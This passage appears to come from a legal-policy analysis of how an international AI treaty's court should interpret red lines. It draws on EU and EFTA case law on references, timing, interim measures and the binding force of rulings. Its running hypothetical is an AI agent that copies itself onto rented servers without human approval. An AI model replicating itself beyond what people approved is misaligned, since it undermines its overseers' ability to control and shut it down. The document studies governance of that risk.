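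The CJEU read the prohibition broadly. A fertilised human egg was an embryo from the start. So was an unfertilised egg that scientists had stimulated to divide, a technique called parthenogenesis, because, according to the written observations submitted to the court, it could begin to develop into a human being as a fertilised egg could. The prohibition also covered research and any invention that required the prior destruction of embryos. The CJEU left the German court to decide the technical question of whether a stem cell taken from an early embryo was itself an embryo. In November 2012 the Federal Court of Justice decided that it was not, and upheld the patent in a narrower form that excluded cells obtained by destroying embryos.

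The Brüstle ruling's point about unfertilised eggs proved wrong. The British patent office relied on it to refuse two patent applications involving such eggs from International Stem Cell, a Californian company. The High Court had evidence that these eggs cannot become human beings, because they lack the paternal DNA needed to form certain supporting tissues. The judge included that fact in the question he referred, asking whether eggs "incapable of developing into human beings" were still embryos.

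This time the CJEU held that an unfertilised egg is an embryo only if it has the inherent capacity to develop into a human being. It left the national court to decide, in the light of current scientific knowledge, whether the egg had that capacity. The British patent office changed its guidance in March 2015.

In 2011 the judges in effect decided a scientific question themselves, based on written submissions. In 2014 they supplied a legal test and let the national court consult the science. The second approach is safer for AI because the facts can change without making the ruling wrong. But courts in two countries could read the same research differently and reach different results. An AI treaty could limit that risk by having its expert body publish statements on how a technology works, which national courts would follow unless a party disproved them.

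The correction also took more than three years. It depended on a company that thought its patents were worth a lawsuit and a judge willing to reopen a point that the CJEU had apparently settled. A treaty should state that courts may refer a question again when the technical evidence has changed. Otherwise, courts may rely on the exception for settled points and apply an outdated answer.

**Gene editing.** A 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and official consent before anyone releases a genetically modified organism into the environment. It exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis, which alters a plant's own DNA without inserting any from another species. For decades, breeders had used radiation or chemicals to cause random changes, then selected the useful plants. Newer gene editing tools such as CRISPR can change DNA at a chosen place. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne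 and several other groups argued that the exemption did not cover these tools, and the French Council of State referred the question to the CJEU.

The exemption has no cut-off date. Advocate General Bobek advised that it covered both old and new forms of mutagenesis, as long as they met the directive's conditions. The judges instead relied on a recital under which the directive should not apply to techniques with a long safety record. They concluded that newer techniques were not exempt and had to follow the full rules. They accepted the French court's premise that the risks of these techniques might prove similar to those of inserting foreign DNA. In November 2018 the Commission's chief scientific advisers criticised the outcome, arguing that a plant's safety depends on its characteristics, not on the method used to produce it.

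The Council of State then applied the ruling more widely than the CJEU had. In February 2020 it told the French government to apply the rules to another technique, in which breeders expose plant cells in a laboratory dish to radiation or chemicals. The Commission objected to the government's draft decree, and the Council of State made a second reference to the CJEU. In 2023 the CJEU answered that growing the cells in a dish was not enough by itself to take a traditional technique outside the exemption.

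That reference corrected the French reading but could not exempt gene editing from the full rules. In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for plants produced with the new techniques. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, more than seven years after the first ruling. The law would treat many edited plants like conventional ones if breeders could have obtained the same changes by traditional methods.

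A red line on self-copying could lead to a similar dispute. Suppose the treaty exempts "established cloud management" to protect ordinary cloud software. An interpreter that followed the 2018 ruling might limit the exemption to methods in use when governments signed the treaty. AI agents would then lose the exemption even if they proved easier to control. The drafter should say whether the exemption depends on how old a method is or on how well people can control it.

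A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to give police units data on their passengers. The units compare the data with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU. The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it much more narrowly. For example, it limited the screening of flights within the EU and the storage of data on passengers who had given no cause for suspicion.

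The judges also held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning AI system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. They reasoned that because such systems are opaque, it could be impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which could prevent that person from challenging the result in court. In October 2023 the Belgian court annulled parts of the national law.

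None of the ten questions mentioned AI. The case challenged legislation, not a particular program, so the judges excluded a whole type of system without examining an example. The ruling clearly covers software that keeps adjusting its own criteria while in use. It is less clear whether it covers a model that learned its criteria from data once and that officials then tested and locked against further changes. The judgment's wording seems to permit such a model, but the judges' concern about opacity applies to it almost as much.

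An AI treaty should therefore require the interpreter to warn the parties and governments before it rules on a technology that the question does not mention. They could then submit technical evidence, and someone might raise the case of the model that no longer changes.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with certain exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also maintained that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

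The Wiesbaden court warned that this division of labour could leave a gap, because the agency would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain the agency's score. The CJEU agreed and ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It left the national court to examine whether German law allowed an exception. In 2024 the German government proposed new rules on scoring, but parliament did not adopt them before its term ended.

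The broad reading stopped companies from avoiding the prohibition by splitting one decision between two firms. An AI developer might try something similar by having one program decide to make a copy and a second program start it. But the broad reading leaves unclear exactly how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. The same score could be a prohibited decision at one bank and only information at another, and national courts may draw that line differently.

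In these cases, the CJEU generally read the protective rule broadly and the exceptions narrowly. Drafters should be careful about assuming that a court interpreting AI prohibitions can do the same. Brüstle risked losing a patent, and the plant breeders faced having to seek consent, but the developer of a self-copying agent could face prison in some countries. A broad reading would therefore again risk retroactive punishment. The treaty could let regulators rely on a broad reading at once to order a system off the market, while courts impose penalties only for conduct after the ruling.

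### When the facts are secret

Developers will often refuse to reveal how their systems work. The CJEU dealt with this problem in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit company cited trade secrets when the customer asked for an explanation. The CJEU held that the company must explain in understandable terms how it had used the customer's data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

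That solution works inside a single national court, but an order for reference goes to every government in the system. Under an AI treaty, some of those governments would be home to the developer's competitors. Since 2024 the CJEU has also published written observations after a case closes, unless their author objects. The national judge should therefore examine the logs and code in private and put only the relevant findings in the order. In the agent case, the interpreter needs to know that no person approved the copies, but it does not need the program's source code.

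National security secrets are harder to handle. A government might say that its armed forces use the agent, or that the logs reveal a weakness attackers could exploit. In ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department (C-300/11, 2013), the British government had refused to let a man with French and Algerian nationality return to the United Kingdom, partly on secret evidence. The CJEU held that the national court must be able to examine all the evidence and decide whether the security claim is justified, and that the person must at least learn the essence of the case against them.

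An AI treaty could apply that rule in the national court and let the judge refer a question on assumed facts. The order would state, for instance, that the agent had copied itself without approval, but not where or for whom. The judge would certify that evidence supported the assumption, and the ruling would apply only if the assumption proved true. Otherwise, a government could block a reference by classifying the facts, because the international court would reject the order as incomplete.

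The interpreter should be stricter about secret evidence that concerns the technology in general. If a government tells the interpreter in confidence that no one can stop self-copying agents, outsiders cannot check the claim, yet it could change what the treaty means in every country. The interpreter should refuse to rely on general technical evidence that the parties and the other governments cannot answer.

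### Two questions for the self-copying agent

A hurried judge in State B might refer this question:

> Must the treaty be interpreted, in light of the principles of transparency and human control, as prohibiting AI agents that can replicate autonomously, and did the company therefore breach it?

The treaty bans systems that "replicate autonomously", but the judge has changed this to systems "capable of" doing so. Since the agent did copy itself, a question about capability is hypothetical, like the questions about training in Like Company. The general principles add nothing, because neither side denies that they matter. In the final clause, the judge asks for a verdict that only State B's court can give. Most seriously, the judge has left out the engineers' standing instruction, which is the reason the two countries disagree.

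A better draft would be:

> 1. Does an AI system "replicate autonomously" if it starts a working copy of itself on servers it has rented, where a person had instructed it to keep a service running and rent servers when needed, but no person had approved that copy or limited the number or location of copies?
>
> 2. If the answer depends on the scope of the instruction, or on whether a person could have stopped the copies in time, what must the national court establish on those points?

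The first question describes a type of conduct without naming the company or its product, so courts elsewhere can use the answer. It includes both the advance instruction, which the company relies on, and the lack of specific approval, which the regulator relies on. The interpreter can answer yes or no. If neither answer is right, the interpreter can respond to the second question with a test that State B's court can apply to the logs.

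The order should explain that a "yes" would require the company to withdraw the agent and a "no" would clear it. It should attach the decision from State A, since the conflict is the reason for the reference, and say which reading the judge prefers. It should also list the technical facts the judge has assumed, with the evidence for each. One might be that engineers could have shut down every copy within an hour. If an agent later spreads faster than people can stop it, another court can see that the first answer depended on that assumption and refer the question again.

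## Managing the wait for an answer

If the international court works at the CJEU's usual pace, it will take well over a year to answer even a well-framed question. Drafters can shorten the wait, but they also have to decide what the self-copying agent may do in the meantime.

### How long references take

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took an average of 16.9 months per reference in 2025. The annual average has stayed between 16.7 and 17.3 months since 2021, according to the Court's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The Court closed 561 preliminary cases in 2025 and had 772 open at the end of the year, so a new reference joins a queue that would take about 16.5 months to clear at that rate. The queue grew slightly in 2025 because the Court received 580 references, 19 more than it closed.

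Most cases wait at an early stage. The Court usually chooses the judges for a case after the written stage, and at the end of 2025 it had not yet done so for 841 of its 1,322 pending cases of all kinds.

The 16.9 months cover only the time a case spends at the CJEU. When the Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's passenger data law in July 2017, the Belgian Constitutional Court took 27 months to refer its questions. The CJEU took another 32 months to answer them, and the Belgian court took 16 more to annul parts of the law. The case lasted more than six years, less than half of which was spent at the CJEU.

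The first references on AI are no faster. Like Company's case against Google has already spent 20 months in Luxembourg without a ruling.

Similar cases may also continue in other courts while a reference is pending. ACA-Europe (2026), an association of supreme administrative courts, reports that Bulgaria's Court of Cassation held in February that only the court that made the reference may suspend its case, with a narrow exception for criminal cases before the Court of Cassation itself. Under such a rule, a second developer could go to prison under an interpretation that the international court was about to reject. An AI treaty should let any court pause a case that depends on a question already referred.

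### Where the months go

Translators first turn the order for reference, or a summary of it, into the EU's other official languages so that every government can read it. Written observations are then due within two months, plus ten days for distance, and translators put them into French, the Court's working language. One judge writes a preliminary report, which the judges use to decide how many of them will sit, whether to hold a hearing and whether they need an Advocate General's opinion. After any hearing or opinion, they deliberate in French, and the judgment then goes to the translators.

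The Court already skips some of these steps. Advocates General gave opinions in 31% of the cases it closed in 2025, down from 39% a year earlier. In the overview that accompanies the *Statistics*, the Court's deputy registrar, Gaudissart, attributes the fall mainly to a lack of new points of law. A court applying an AI treaty could not save much time this way at first, because almost every question would be new.

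An AI interpreter would probably receive too few cases to have a queue, but it would still need time for translation, observations and deliberation. The CJEU's expedited cases give a rough idea of how much time, because they go to the front of the queue but every government can still file observations. They took 7.4 months on average in 2025. That average covers only a few cases, but it suggests that an interpreter with no backlog could answer an ordinary question in seven or eight months.

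### The transfer to the General Court

The EU has tried to shorten the queue by sending some references elsewhere. Since 1 October 2024, the General Court has answered questions in six areas:

- value added tax
- excise duties
- the Customs Code
- the tariff classification of goods
- compensation for delayed or stranded passengers
- trading in greenhouse gas allowances

National courts still send these references to the Court of Justice, which checks each one and keeps any that raise a separate question about the EU treaties, international law, general principles of EU law or fundamental rights. By the end of 2025, national courts had sent 99 references in the six areas. The Court of Justice had passed on 79, kept 11 and was still examining most of the others.

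The General Court gave its first preliminary ruling on 9 July 2025 in *Gotek*, a case about excise duty on goods that existed only on false invoices. The case took less than nine months, according to *Девет месеца след като му бе предоставена компетентност* (2025), a Bulgarian-language press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. One quick judgment from a court with few references is weak evidence that the transfer will shorten waits generally. At the Court of Justice, the average wait fell by only about nine days in 2025, and the number of pending references still rose.

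The transfer works because tax and customs disputes are numerous and often alike. Disputes about AI red lines would be few and varied, at least for the first few years, so a second court would add a step to sort cases between the courts and save little time.

### Urgent and expedited cases

The urgent procedure, known as the PPU, has existed since 2008. It covers only border control, asylum, immigration, police cooperation and judicial cooperation between member states. The national court normally asks for it, and a designated group of judges decides whether to grant it.

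Most of the time is saved in the written stage. Only the parties, the referring court's own government, the Commission and any other EU institution whose act is at issue may file written observations. Other governments can present arguments only at the hearing. In an extremely urgent case, the judges may omit the written stage.

The expedited procedure is open to references on any subject. The President of the Court decides whether a case needs it, and can then cut the period for observations from two months to as little as 15 days. Every government may still submit observations, but the President can ask governments to address only the essential points of law.

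Courts and litigants ask for a faster answer far more often than they get one. Gaudissart counts 88 cases in 2025, about a tenth of all new cases, in which someone requested or proposed the urgent or expedited procedure. The Court used the urgent procedure in four cases and granted two applications for the expedited one. Without a request, the President expedited a third case, on the EU's rules for protecting people who flee a conflict in large numbers. Between 2021 and 2025, the Court granted 28 requests for the urgent procedure and refused 67. It granted 15 requests for the expedited procedure and refused 159.

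The table shows how long the four urgent cases took. The dates for *Adrar* are exact because *Request for a preliminary ruling* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) records that the Dutch court made and lodged its reference on the same day. The other starting dates are estimates based on the case numbers, which the Court assigns in order of arrival.

| Case | Referring court | Subject | Reference | Judgment | Duration |
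|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kachev (C-135/25 PPU) | Bulgarian Supreme Court of Cassation | Retrial after a trial in the defendant's absence | February 2025 | 20 May 2025 | About three months |
| Kamekris (C-219/25 PPU) | Montpellier Court of Appeal | Extradition to Georgia | March 2025 | 19 June 2025 | About three months |
| Adrar (C-313/25 PPU) | District Court of The Hague | Immigration detention | 6 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 121 days |
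| Rastoshev (C-712/25 PPU) | Sofia City Court | French arrest warrant | Early November 2025 | 12 February 2026 | Just over three months |

These durations are typical. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Breian* (2024), an urgent case, in 90 days, and the 2025 average was 3.4 months.

National courts can move quickly too. The Kamekris case began in January 2025, when French police arrested a man whom Georgia wanted to imprison for life. A Belgian court refused to extradite him a few weeks later, and the Montpellier court asked the CJEU whether it had to do the same. *Mutual Recognition of Extradition Decisions*, an article in the journal eucrim, dates the Advocate General's opinion to 22 May, four weeks before the judgment, and the French court's refusal to extradite to 8 July, 19 days after the judgment. The whole French case took about six months.

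Rastoshev is closer to the dispute over the agent because it arose from two conflicting readings of the same rule. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that some Bulgarian judgments treated an offence committed partly in Bulgaria as reason enough to refuse another country's arrest warrant, while others required judges to weigh all the circumstances. The CJEU chose the second reading, but it did not need the technical evidence that a question about self-copying software would often require.

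A court with a question about the EU's own AI prohibitions would struggle to use either the urgent procedure (PPU) or the expedited procedure. Lawmakers based the AI Act on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, which fall outside the PPU. The expedited procedure is available, but the CJEU has repeatedly held that heavy financial losses or a large number of affected people do not justify it on their own. All four urgent cases of 2025 concerned criminal proceedings, extradition or detention. An AI treaty needs a different test, under which a case is urgent if the disputed system is still running and could cause irreversible harm. The referring judge could certify both points, and the interpreter could have seven days to accept or refuse urgent treatment.

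### The wait compared with AI progress

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of the tasks they complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. An average CJEU reference takes 16.9 months, or about 4.7 doublings. If the trend holds, task length would rise about 26-fold in that time. A developer whose agent could manage a one-hour task when the judge sent the question might be selling one that could manage a 26-hour task by the time of the ruling.

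By then the agent in the case file would be obsolete, and the evidence of how quickly engineers could shut down its copies might be too. The dispute might also have ended. The CJEU does not answer questions in a case that no longer needs a decision, so a reference about whether to withdraw the agent could lapse once the company retired it. The case would still need a decision if it involved a fine for copies the agent had already made.

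METR's figure mostly measures software tasks, however, and a 26-fold rise in task length does not mean that an agent is 26 times better at copying itself or evading shutdown. The figure is also a poor guide to how fast a legal interpretation goes out of date. If the interpreter rules that a person must approve each copy, courts can apply that to an agent of any ability, but a ruling tied to current science, like the one in Brüstle, goes out of date much faster.

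A slow ruling can therefore still settle what the treaty means for later cases, but it can do little about the risk from the agent during the wait. The treaty needs rules on interim measures to address that risk.

### Who bears the risk meanwhile

A reference does not stop or permit the disputed conduct. The President of the CJEU confirmed in 2001, in a case about compulsory military service in Germany, that the Court cannot order interim measures in a reference because the dispute remains with the national court. EU law sets out when national courts may or must order such measures, mainly through three judgments.

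In the first, *Factortame* (1990), a British law of 1988 barred most Spanish-owned vessels from the British fishing register. The owners said that this breached Community law, but the House of Lords believed that English law prevented it from suspending an Act of Parliament while the CJEU considered the point. The CJEU held that a national court must set aside a national rule if that rule is all that prevents it from granting interim relief. The House of Lords then ordered the government not to apply the law to the owners who had sued, and in 1991 the CJEU found that the nationality conditions were unlawful.

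In *Zuckerfabrik* (1991), German sugar producers wanted a national court to suspend a Community levy. The CJEU allowed this only under strict conditions. The national court must seriously doubt that the Community rule is valid, and must refer that question to the CJEU unless another court already has. The case must be urgent, and the applicant must face serious and irreparable damage, which normally excludes purely financial loss. The national court must also take the Community's interests into account, and may require a financial guarantee.

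*Atlanta* (1995) extended those conditions to orders that create a new temporary right. A court in Frankfurt had ordered extra import licences for banana traders who were challenging an EU quota. The CJEU held that national courts may make such orders, but must consider what would happen to the EU's rules if many other courts did the same. The CJEU upheld the quota on the same day, so the traders had never been entitled to the extra licences.

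*Zuckerfabrik* and *Atlanta* both concern claims that a rule is invalid. In the agent's case, everyone accepts that the prohibition is valid and disagrees only about what it means, so an AI treaty could not simply copy the conditions from those cases and would have to choose its own starting point.

Under a default ban, the company would switch off its agent when the judge made the reference and keep it off until the answer came. This would protect the public if the regulator was right. But the ban might last for the agent's whole commercial life even if the accusation later failed, and a regulator with a weak case would have no reason to hurry. Under *Zuckerfabrik*, the company's lost revenue would probably not count as irreparable harm, so that loss would seldom persuade a court to lift the ban early.

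Letting the agent run by default until the court answers would reverse the incentives, because the company would gain from every month of delay. If the company lost, a court could fine it, but a fine would not bring back copies of the agent that had spread to untraceable servers.

Money can usually repair the harm from a wrongful ban but may not repair the harm from a wrongful permission. This difference favours caution, but alone it would justify switching off any system that a regulator accused of anything. The regulator should at least have to show that its reading is seriously arguable and that the harm it fears could be irreversible. In the hypothetical, employees found the copies the next morning. If they could also shut down every copy, a complete ban would be hard to justify.

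A narrower order would usually be better than either default. The court could let the agent keep serving customers, provided a person approves each new copy. It could also limit the number of copies, require the company to keep its logs, and have engineers test the shutdown procedure every week. These conditions would stop the disputed conduct with little inconvenience to the company. If the company could not meet them, for example because it did not know where its copies were, the court should order it to shut the agent down. If the final ruling cleared the agent, the state that had restricted it could pay part of the company's losses, which would discourage careless accusations.

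Conditions in one country would not be enough if the agent could rent servers in another. State A's court might require approval for each copy while State B's court required nothing, leaving the two countries as divided as before. The treaty should therefore let the international court set temporary conditions that apply in every member state, a power the CJEU lacks in preliminary references.

### Three timetables

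The table shows how a reference that reached the interpreter on 1 March 2027 might proceed on three tracks. The total times for the ordinary and urgent tracks are close to the CJEU's averages, but the intermediate dates are illustrative. The last column is a proposal that goes well beyond anything the CJEU does. The bottom row applies METR's trend.

| Stage | Ordinary track | Urgent track | Days-long track |
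|---|---|---|---|
| Order arrives | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Interpreter accepts the faster track | Not needed | 8 March | 2 March |
| Written observations close | 30 June | 2 April | 5 March |
| Hearing | February 2028 | 3 May | 8 March, by video |
| Advocate General's opinion | April 2028 | 21 May | None |
| Answer | Late July 2028 | 14 June 2027 | 11 March 2027 |
| Rise in AI task length by then | About 26-fold | Almost double | About 7% |

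The ordinary track keeps the full procedure. Each government can file observations, independent engineers have time to test the company's claims about its software, and the judges can explain why they rejected each argument. This track suits cases where the company has already withdrawn the system or accepted conditions that remove the danger.

On the urgent track, most governments could not file written observations, so they could not give the judges technical evidence to study before the hearing. The judges would have to rely mainly on the facts in the national court's order. An AI treaty could partly make up for this by letting its expert body file a short technical statement in every urgent case. The judges could still give full reasons, as the CJEU does in its urgent judgments.

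In ten days, nobody could test the software properly, and each party might be limited to five pages. The judges would have no Advocate General's opinion and might write only a page or two of reasons. The draft superintelligence agreement sets even shorter deadlines, but they apply to governments answering accusations, not to judges interpreting the text.

A better model comes from the law of the sea. When a ship's flag state complains that another country has not released the ship promptly on payment of a bond, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea must normally hear the case within 15 days and give judgment within 14 days of the hearing. In its first case, in 1997, the tribunal took 21 days to order Guinea to release the oil tanker *Saiga* on payment of a bond. It ruled on the legality of the seizure later, in July 1999.

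An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way. The days-long track would settle only what the agent may do for the time being, and the interpreter would use the urgent track to decide what "replicate autonomously" means. The temporary order would expire on 14 June 2027, the date by which the urgent ruling was due, unless the judges gave reasons for extending it. No court could base a conviction on the order, but a company could face a penalty for ignoring its conditions.

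## Setting the legal force of the answer

The treaty must specify the legal effect of the interpreter's answer. Suppose a court in State B refers a question, and the interpreter rules that a system "replicates autonomously" if no person approved the particular copy. The court needs to know whether it must follow that reading. Courts in State A and elsewhere need to know whether the ruling binds them too, and the company needs to know whether it applies to copies the agent made before the ruling. In the EU, a ruling has all three effects, with some exceptions.

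### Whom a ruling binds in the EU

A preliminary ruling binds the court that asked for it and any higher court that later hears the same case. The treaties do not specify the ruling's effect on everyone else, so the CJEU had to decide that.

When three Dutch importers contested customs duties on goods from West Germany, the Dutch tax court sent the CJEU the same two questions that another importer's case, *Van Gend en Loos*, had already raised. The CJEU answered them in that case on 5 February 1963, and the European Commission argued that the new references no longer had any purpose. Seven weeks after that ruling, the judges rejected the Commission's argument in *Da Costa en Schaake NV and Others/Nederlandse Belastingadministratie* (Court of Justice of the EU, 1963). They held that the authority of an earlier interpretation can release a court of last instance from its duty to refer, but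 that any national court remains free to ask again. Since the Dutch court had raised nothing new, they repeated the earlier answer.

A court in another member state may therefore follow the existing ruling or send a new question, but it may not apply its own reading instead.

*International Chemical Corporation* (1981) dealt with rulings that strike down a Community rule. In cases decided in 1977, the CJEU had struck down a regulation that made producers of animal feed buy surplus skimmed-milk powder. According to an Advocate General's opinion, it did so because the price was disproportionate and the burden fell unfairly on some farmers. An Italian company that had not taken part in those cases then relied on them in its own claim. The CJEU held that its declaration of invalidity gave every national court sufficient reason to treat the regulation as void. National courts could still ask the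 CJEU about the scope or consequences of the invalidity.

An AI treaty would need both rules. *Da Costa* would cover the meaning of "autonomously". The 1981 rule would matter if an expert body updated the treaty's technical annexes and the interpreter found that an update exceeded that body's powers. If the update stayed in force in some countries but not others, developers would face different limits under the same annex.

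### Conduct before the ruling

In *Denkavit italiana* (1980), the CJEU explained that an interpretation states what a rule has meant since it took effect. National courts must therefore apply that interpretation to events before the ruling, unless the case is already closed, for instance by a final judgment or an expired time limit.

The CJEU can limit this effect but seldom does. The best-known exception is *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), in which a Belgian flight attendant claimed the same pay as her male colleagues. The court held that employees could rely directly on the treaty's equal pay rule, which should have applied in full in the original member states since 1962. But the Commission had never sued the governments that were slow to apply it, and back pay for so many years might have bankrupted some employers. The court therefore allowed claims for periods before the judgment only from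 people who had already started proceedings.

Later judgments set two conditions for limiting a ruling's effect. The people affected must have acted in good faith, and there must be a risk of serious difficulties. A large financial cost alone does not meet the second condition. Only the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) may impose a limit, and it must do so in the judgment that first gives the interpretation. In *Roquette Frères* (1994), the CJEU held that if it limits the effect of a ruling that a regulation is invalid, it also decides whether the litigant who brought the challenge should still benefit from the ruling.

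This backward effect mostly produces claims for money when the rule grants a right, such as equal pay, but when the rule is a prohibition, people can discover they have been breaking the law for years. If the treaty took effect in January 2027 and the interpreter ruled in July 2028, every developer whose agents had copied themselves in the meantime under a general instruction would have crossed a red line, including those whose regulators had told them this was lawful.

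Such reassurance can offer little protection under EU competition law. A group of Austrian freight companies agreed on tariffs after an Austrian court classed their arrangement as a minor cartel and a law firm advised them that it was legal. In *Schenker* (2013), the CJEU held that neither a lawyer's advice nor a national competition authority's decision shields a company from a fine if the company has misread EU law.

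Criminal law gives people more protection, because Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids retroactive punishment. The article still lets courts clarify an offence gradually. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), the Strasbourg court accepted a man's conviction for raping his wife, although English law had traditionally exempted husbands. It reasoned that he could reasonably have foreseen that the courts would abandon the exemption. Heavy administrative fines can also count as criminal penalties under the Convention, so a drafter cannot avoid Article 7 by leaving punishment to a regulator.

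It is debatable whether the company could have foreseen the ruling. State A's regulator had published the stricter reading, which warned other developers, but State B's court had cleared the company. It would be harsh to imprison engineers for failing to predict which of the two was right.

The CJEU had to retreat over a similar problem. In *Taricco* (2015), it told Italian courts to disregard time limits on prosecution that were letting too many serious VAT frauds go unpunished. Italy's Constitutional Court sent a new question, objecting that defendants could not have known of this rule when they acted, and made clear that it might refuse to apply the rule. In December 2017 the CJEU answered that Italian courts need not disregard the time limits if doing so would violate the principle that the law must define crimes and penalties in advance. The freedom to ask again, which the CJEU had preserved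 in *Da Costa*, let both courts avoid open conflict.

An AI treaty should not depend on such a rescue. It can limit punishment to conduct after the ruling but still allow compensation for conduct from the date of the prohibition. A woman who had sued over fabricated intimate images before the ruling would then keep her claim. The limit on punishment needs an exception for conduct that was unlawful on any reasonable reading of the prohibition. Otherwise, a developer could ignore a plain prohibition without punishment until the interpreter ruled on it.

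The backward effect also helps defendants. If the interpreter adopted State B's lenient reading, companies that State A had fined could ask for refunds, and anyone State A had convicted should be able to have the case reopened.

### Norway and the EFTA Court

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) but are not EU members. Their courts can put questions about EEA law to the EFTA Court in Luxembourg, which replies with an advisory opinion. Negotiators had first considered giving the CJEU this task. In December 1991 the CJEU objected that giving merely advisory answers would be unacceptable, because it would change the nature of a court whose judgments are binding.

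The EFTA Court (2025) counted 195 advisory opinion cases between 1994 and 1 June 2025, 93 of them from Norwegian courts. Norwegian judges have also written most openly about how they treat the answers. Jens Edvin Skoghøy, then a judge of Norway's Supreme Court, told a seminar that national courts must form their own view of each opinion but need very strong reasons to depart from it. In *What does the Supreme Court expect from an answer of the EFTA Court*, Skoghøy (2014) wrote that a court should depart from an opinion without support from a later CJEU judgment only if the opinion is "obviously untenable". He added that the EFTA Court should explain itself more fully than the CJEU does because it has to persuade its readers.

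The most public quarrel followed a thinly reasoned opinion. In the *STX* case, shipbuilding firms challenged Norwegian rules that made employers pay for posted workers' travel, board and lodging. In 2013 the Supreme Court questioned the EFTA Court's reading of the EU directive on posted workers, then upheld the rules on another ground. Nordic Labour Journal's *The Efta court clashes with Norway's Supreme Court* reported that the EFTA Court's president, Carl Baudenbacher, accused the Supreme Court in a Norwegian law journal of disloyalty to the EEA agreement. By then the EFTA Court had explained its reasoning more fully in another case. Skoghøy found the fuller explanation convincing and suggested that it might have prevented the dispute.

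In *Fosen-Linjen*, the EFTA Court advised in 2017 that any breach of the rules on public contracts could entitle a losing bidder to damages. Norway's Supreme Court doubted this and asked again, and in 2019 the EFTA Court replied that a breach alone was not enough. In *Revisiting the Fosen-Linjen Saga on threshold for procurement damages*, Sanchez-Graells notes that the second opinion brought EEA law back into line with EU law.

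A clearer test of disobedience seemed likely in 2026. The Supreme Court had asked whether EEA law applied to temporary workers on vessels serving Norway's offshore oil industry. After 13 months, the EFTA Court replied in February that it did, contrary to the Norwegian government's long-standing position. The law firm Schjødt's *Saga Subsea* (2026) explains that Norwegian courts give such opinions "significant weight" and require "particularly weighty reasons" to depart from them, but it does not rule out that the political importance of the continental shelf would be such a reason. The government gave notice that it would ask the Supreme Court to reject the opinion. *Forlik stanser Høyesteretts avklaring om EØS på sokkelen* (Ulvin, 2026) reports that the parties settled on 10 September, about six weeks before eleven judges were due to hear the case.

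The government has lost other cases in which it had much at stake. On 13 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that officials should have assessed the emissions from burning the fields' oil and gas before approving several North Sea developments. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026) records that the judges were unanimous on this point and agreed with the EFTA Court. They split six to five on how extensive the assessment must be, a question nobody had put to the EFTA Court. The Supreme Court also applied the EFTA Court's interpretation when it ruled that the permits for a mine at Engebøfjellet were invalid, according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *The permits for mining at Engebøfjellet are invalid*.

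### Advisory opinions from Strasbourg

Protocol 16 to the European Convention on Human Rights lets the highest courts of participating states ask the European Court of Human Rights about a point of principle in a pending case. It took effect in August 2018. By late November 2026 the Strasbourg court had delivered ten opinions, refused four requests and discontinued one, and one more request was pending, according to its *Advisory opinions* page.

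These opinions take at least as long as a preliminary ruling from a court without a backlog. Four of the first seven took six to ten months and the other three took 14 to 19, according to the Council of Europe's *CDDH Report on the First Effects of Protocol No. 16* (2025). The ninth took just under nine months. Ukraine's Supreme Court submitted its request on 7 January 2026 (ACA-Europe, *Flash News*, 2026) and received the opinion on 29 September.

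Compliance looks good so far. All the courts that had decided their cases by the time of the Council of Europe's survey said that the opinion had helped. Armenia's Constitutional Court struck down legal provisions after receiving one, and France's Court of Cassation changed its case law on children born to surrogate mothers abroad. Courts in Denmark, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom also used the surrogacy opinion, although their countries had not ratified the protocol. But the sample is tiny, and the surveyed courts were describing their own behaviour and had all chosen to ask for an opinion. In most cases, the judges giving the opinion also set out criteria and left the national court to weigh them, which makes an opinion easy to follow.

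Both systems also back their advisory opinions with binding procedures. The body that supervises the EEA agreement can sue a state before the EFTA Court, whose judgments in these actions are binding. The court had dealt with 149 of them by June 2025. A litigant who loses because a national court ignored a Strasbourg opinion can bring a complaint under the Convention, and the Strasbourg court will apply the same interpretation in a binding judgment. Neither system's record shows how national courts would treat an advisory opinion that nobody could enforce, which is what an AI treaty would offer if it provided only for opinions.

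### Open refusals inside the EU

Even a binding ruling needs a national court to apply it. The Czech Constitutional Court was the first to declare a CJEU judgment beyond the EU's powers, in a 2012 dispute about pensions from the former Czechoslovakia. Three later refusals by national courts attracted more attention.

The Danish company Ajos dismissed Karsten Eigil Rasmussen in 2009, when he was 60, and refused him a severance payment because he qualified for a pension. The CJEU had already found in another case that the Danish law behind this refusal discriminated on grounds of age. Denmark's Supreme Court asked whether it could still apply the law between private parties, since Ajos had relied on it. In April 2016 the CJEU ruled that it could not, and that national judges had to interpret the law in line with the EU principle against age discrimination or, if that was impossible, set it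 aside.

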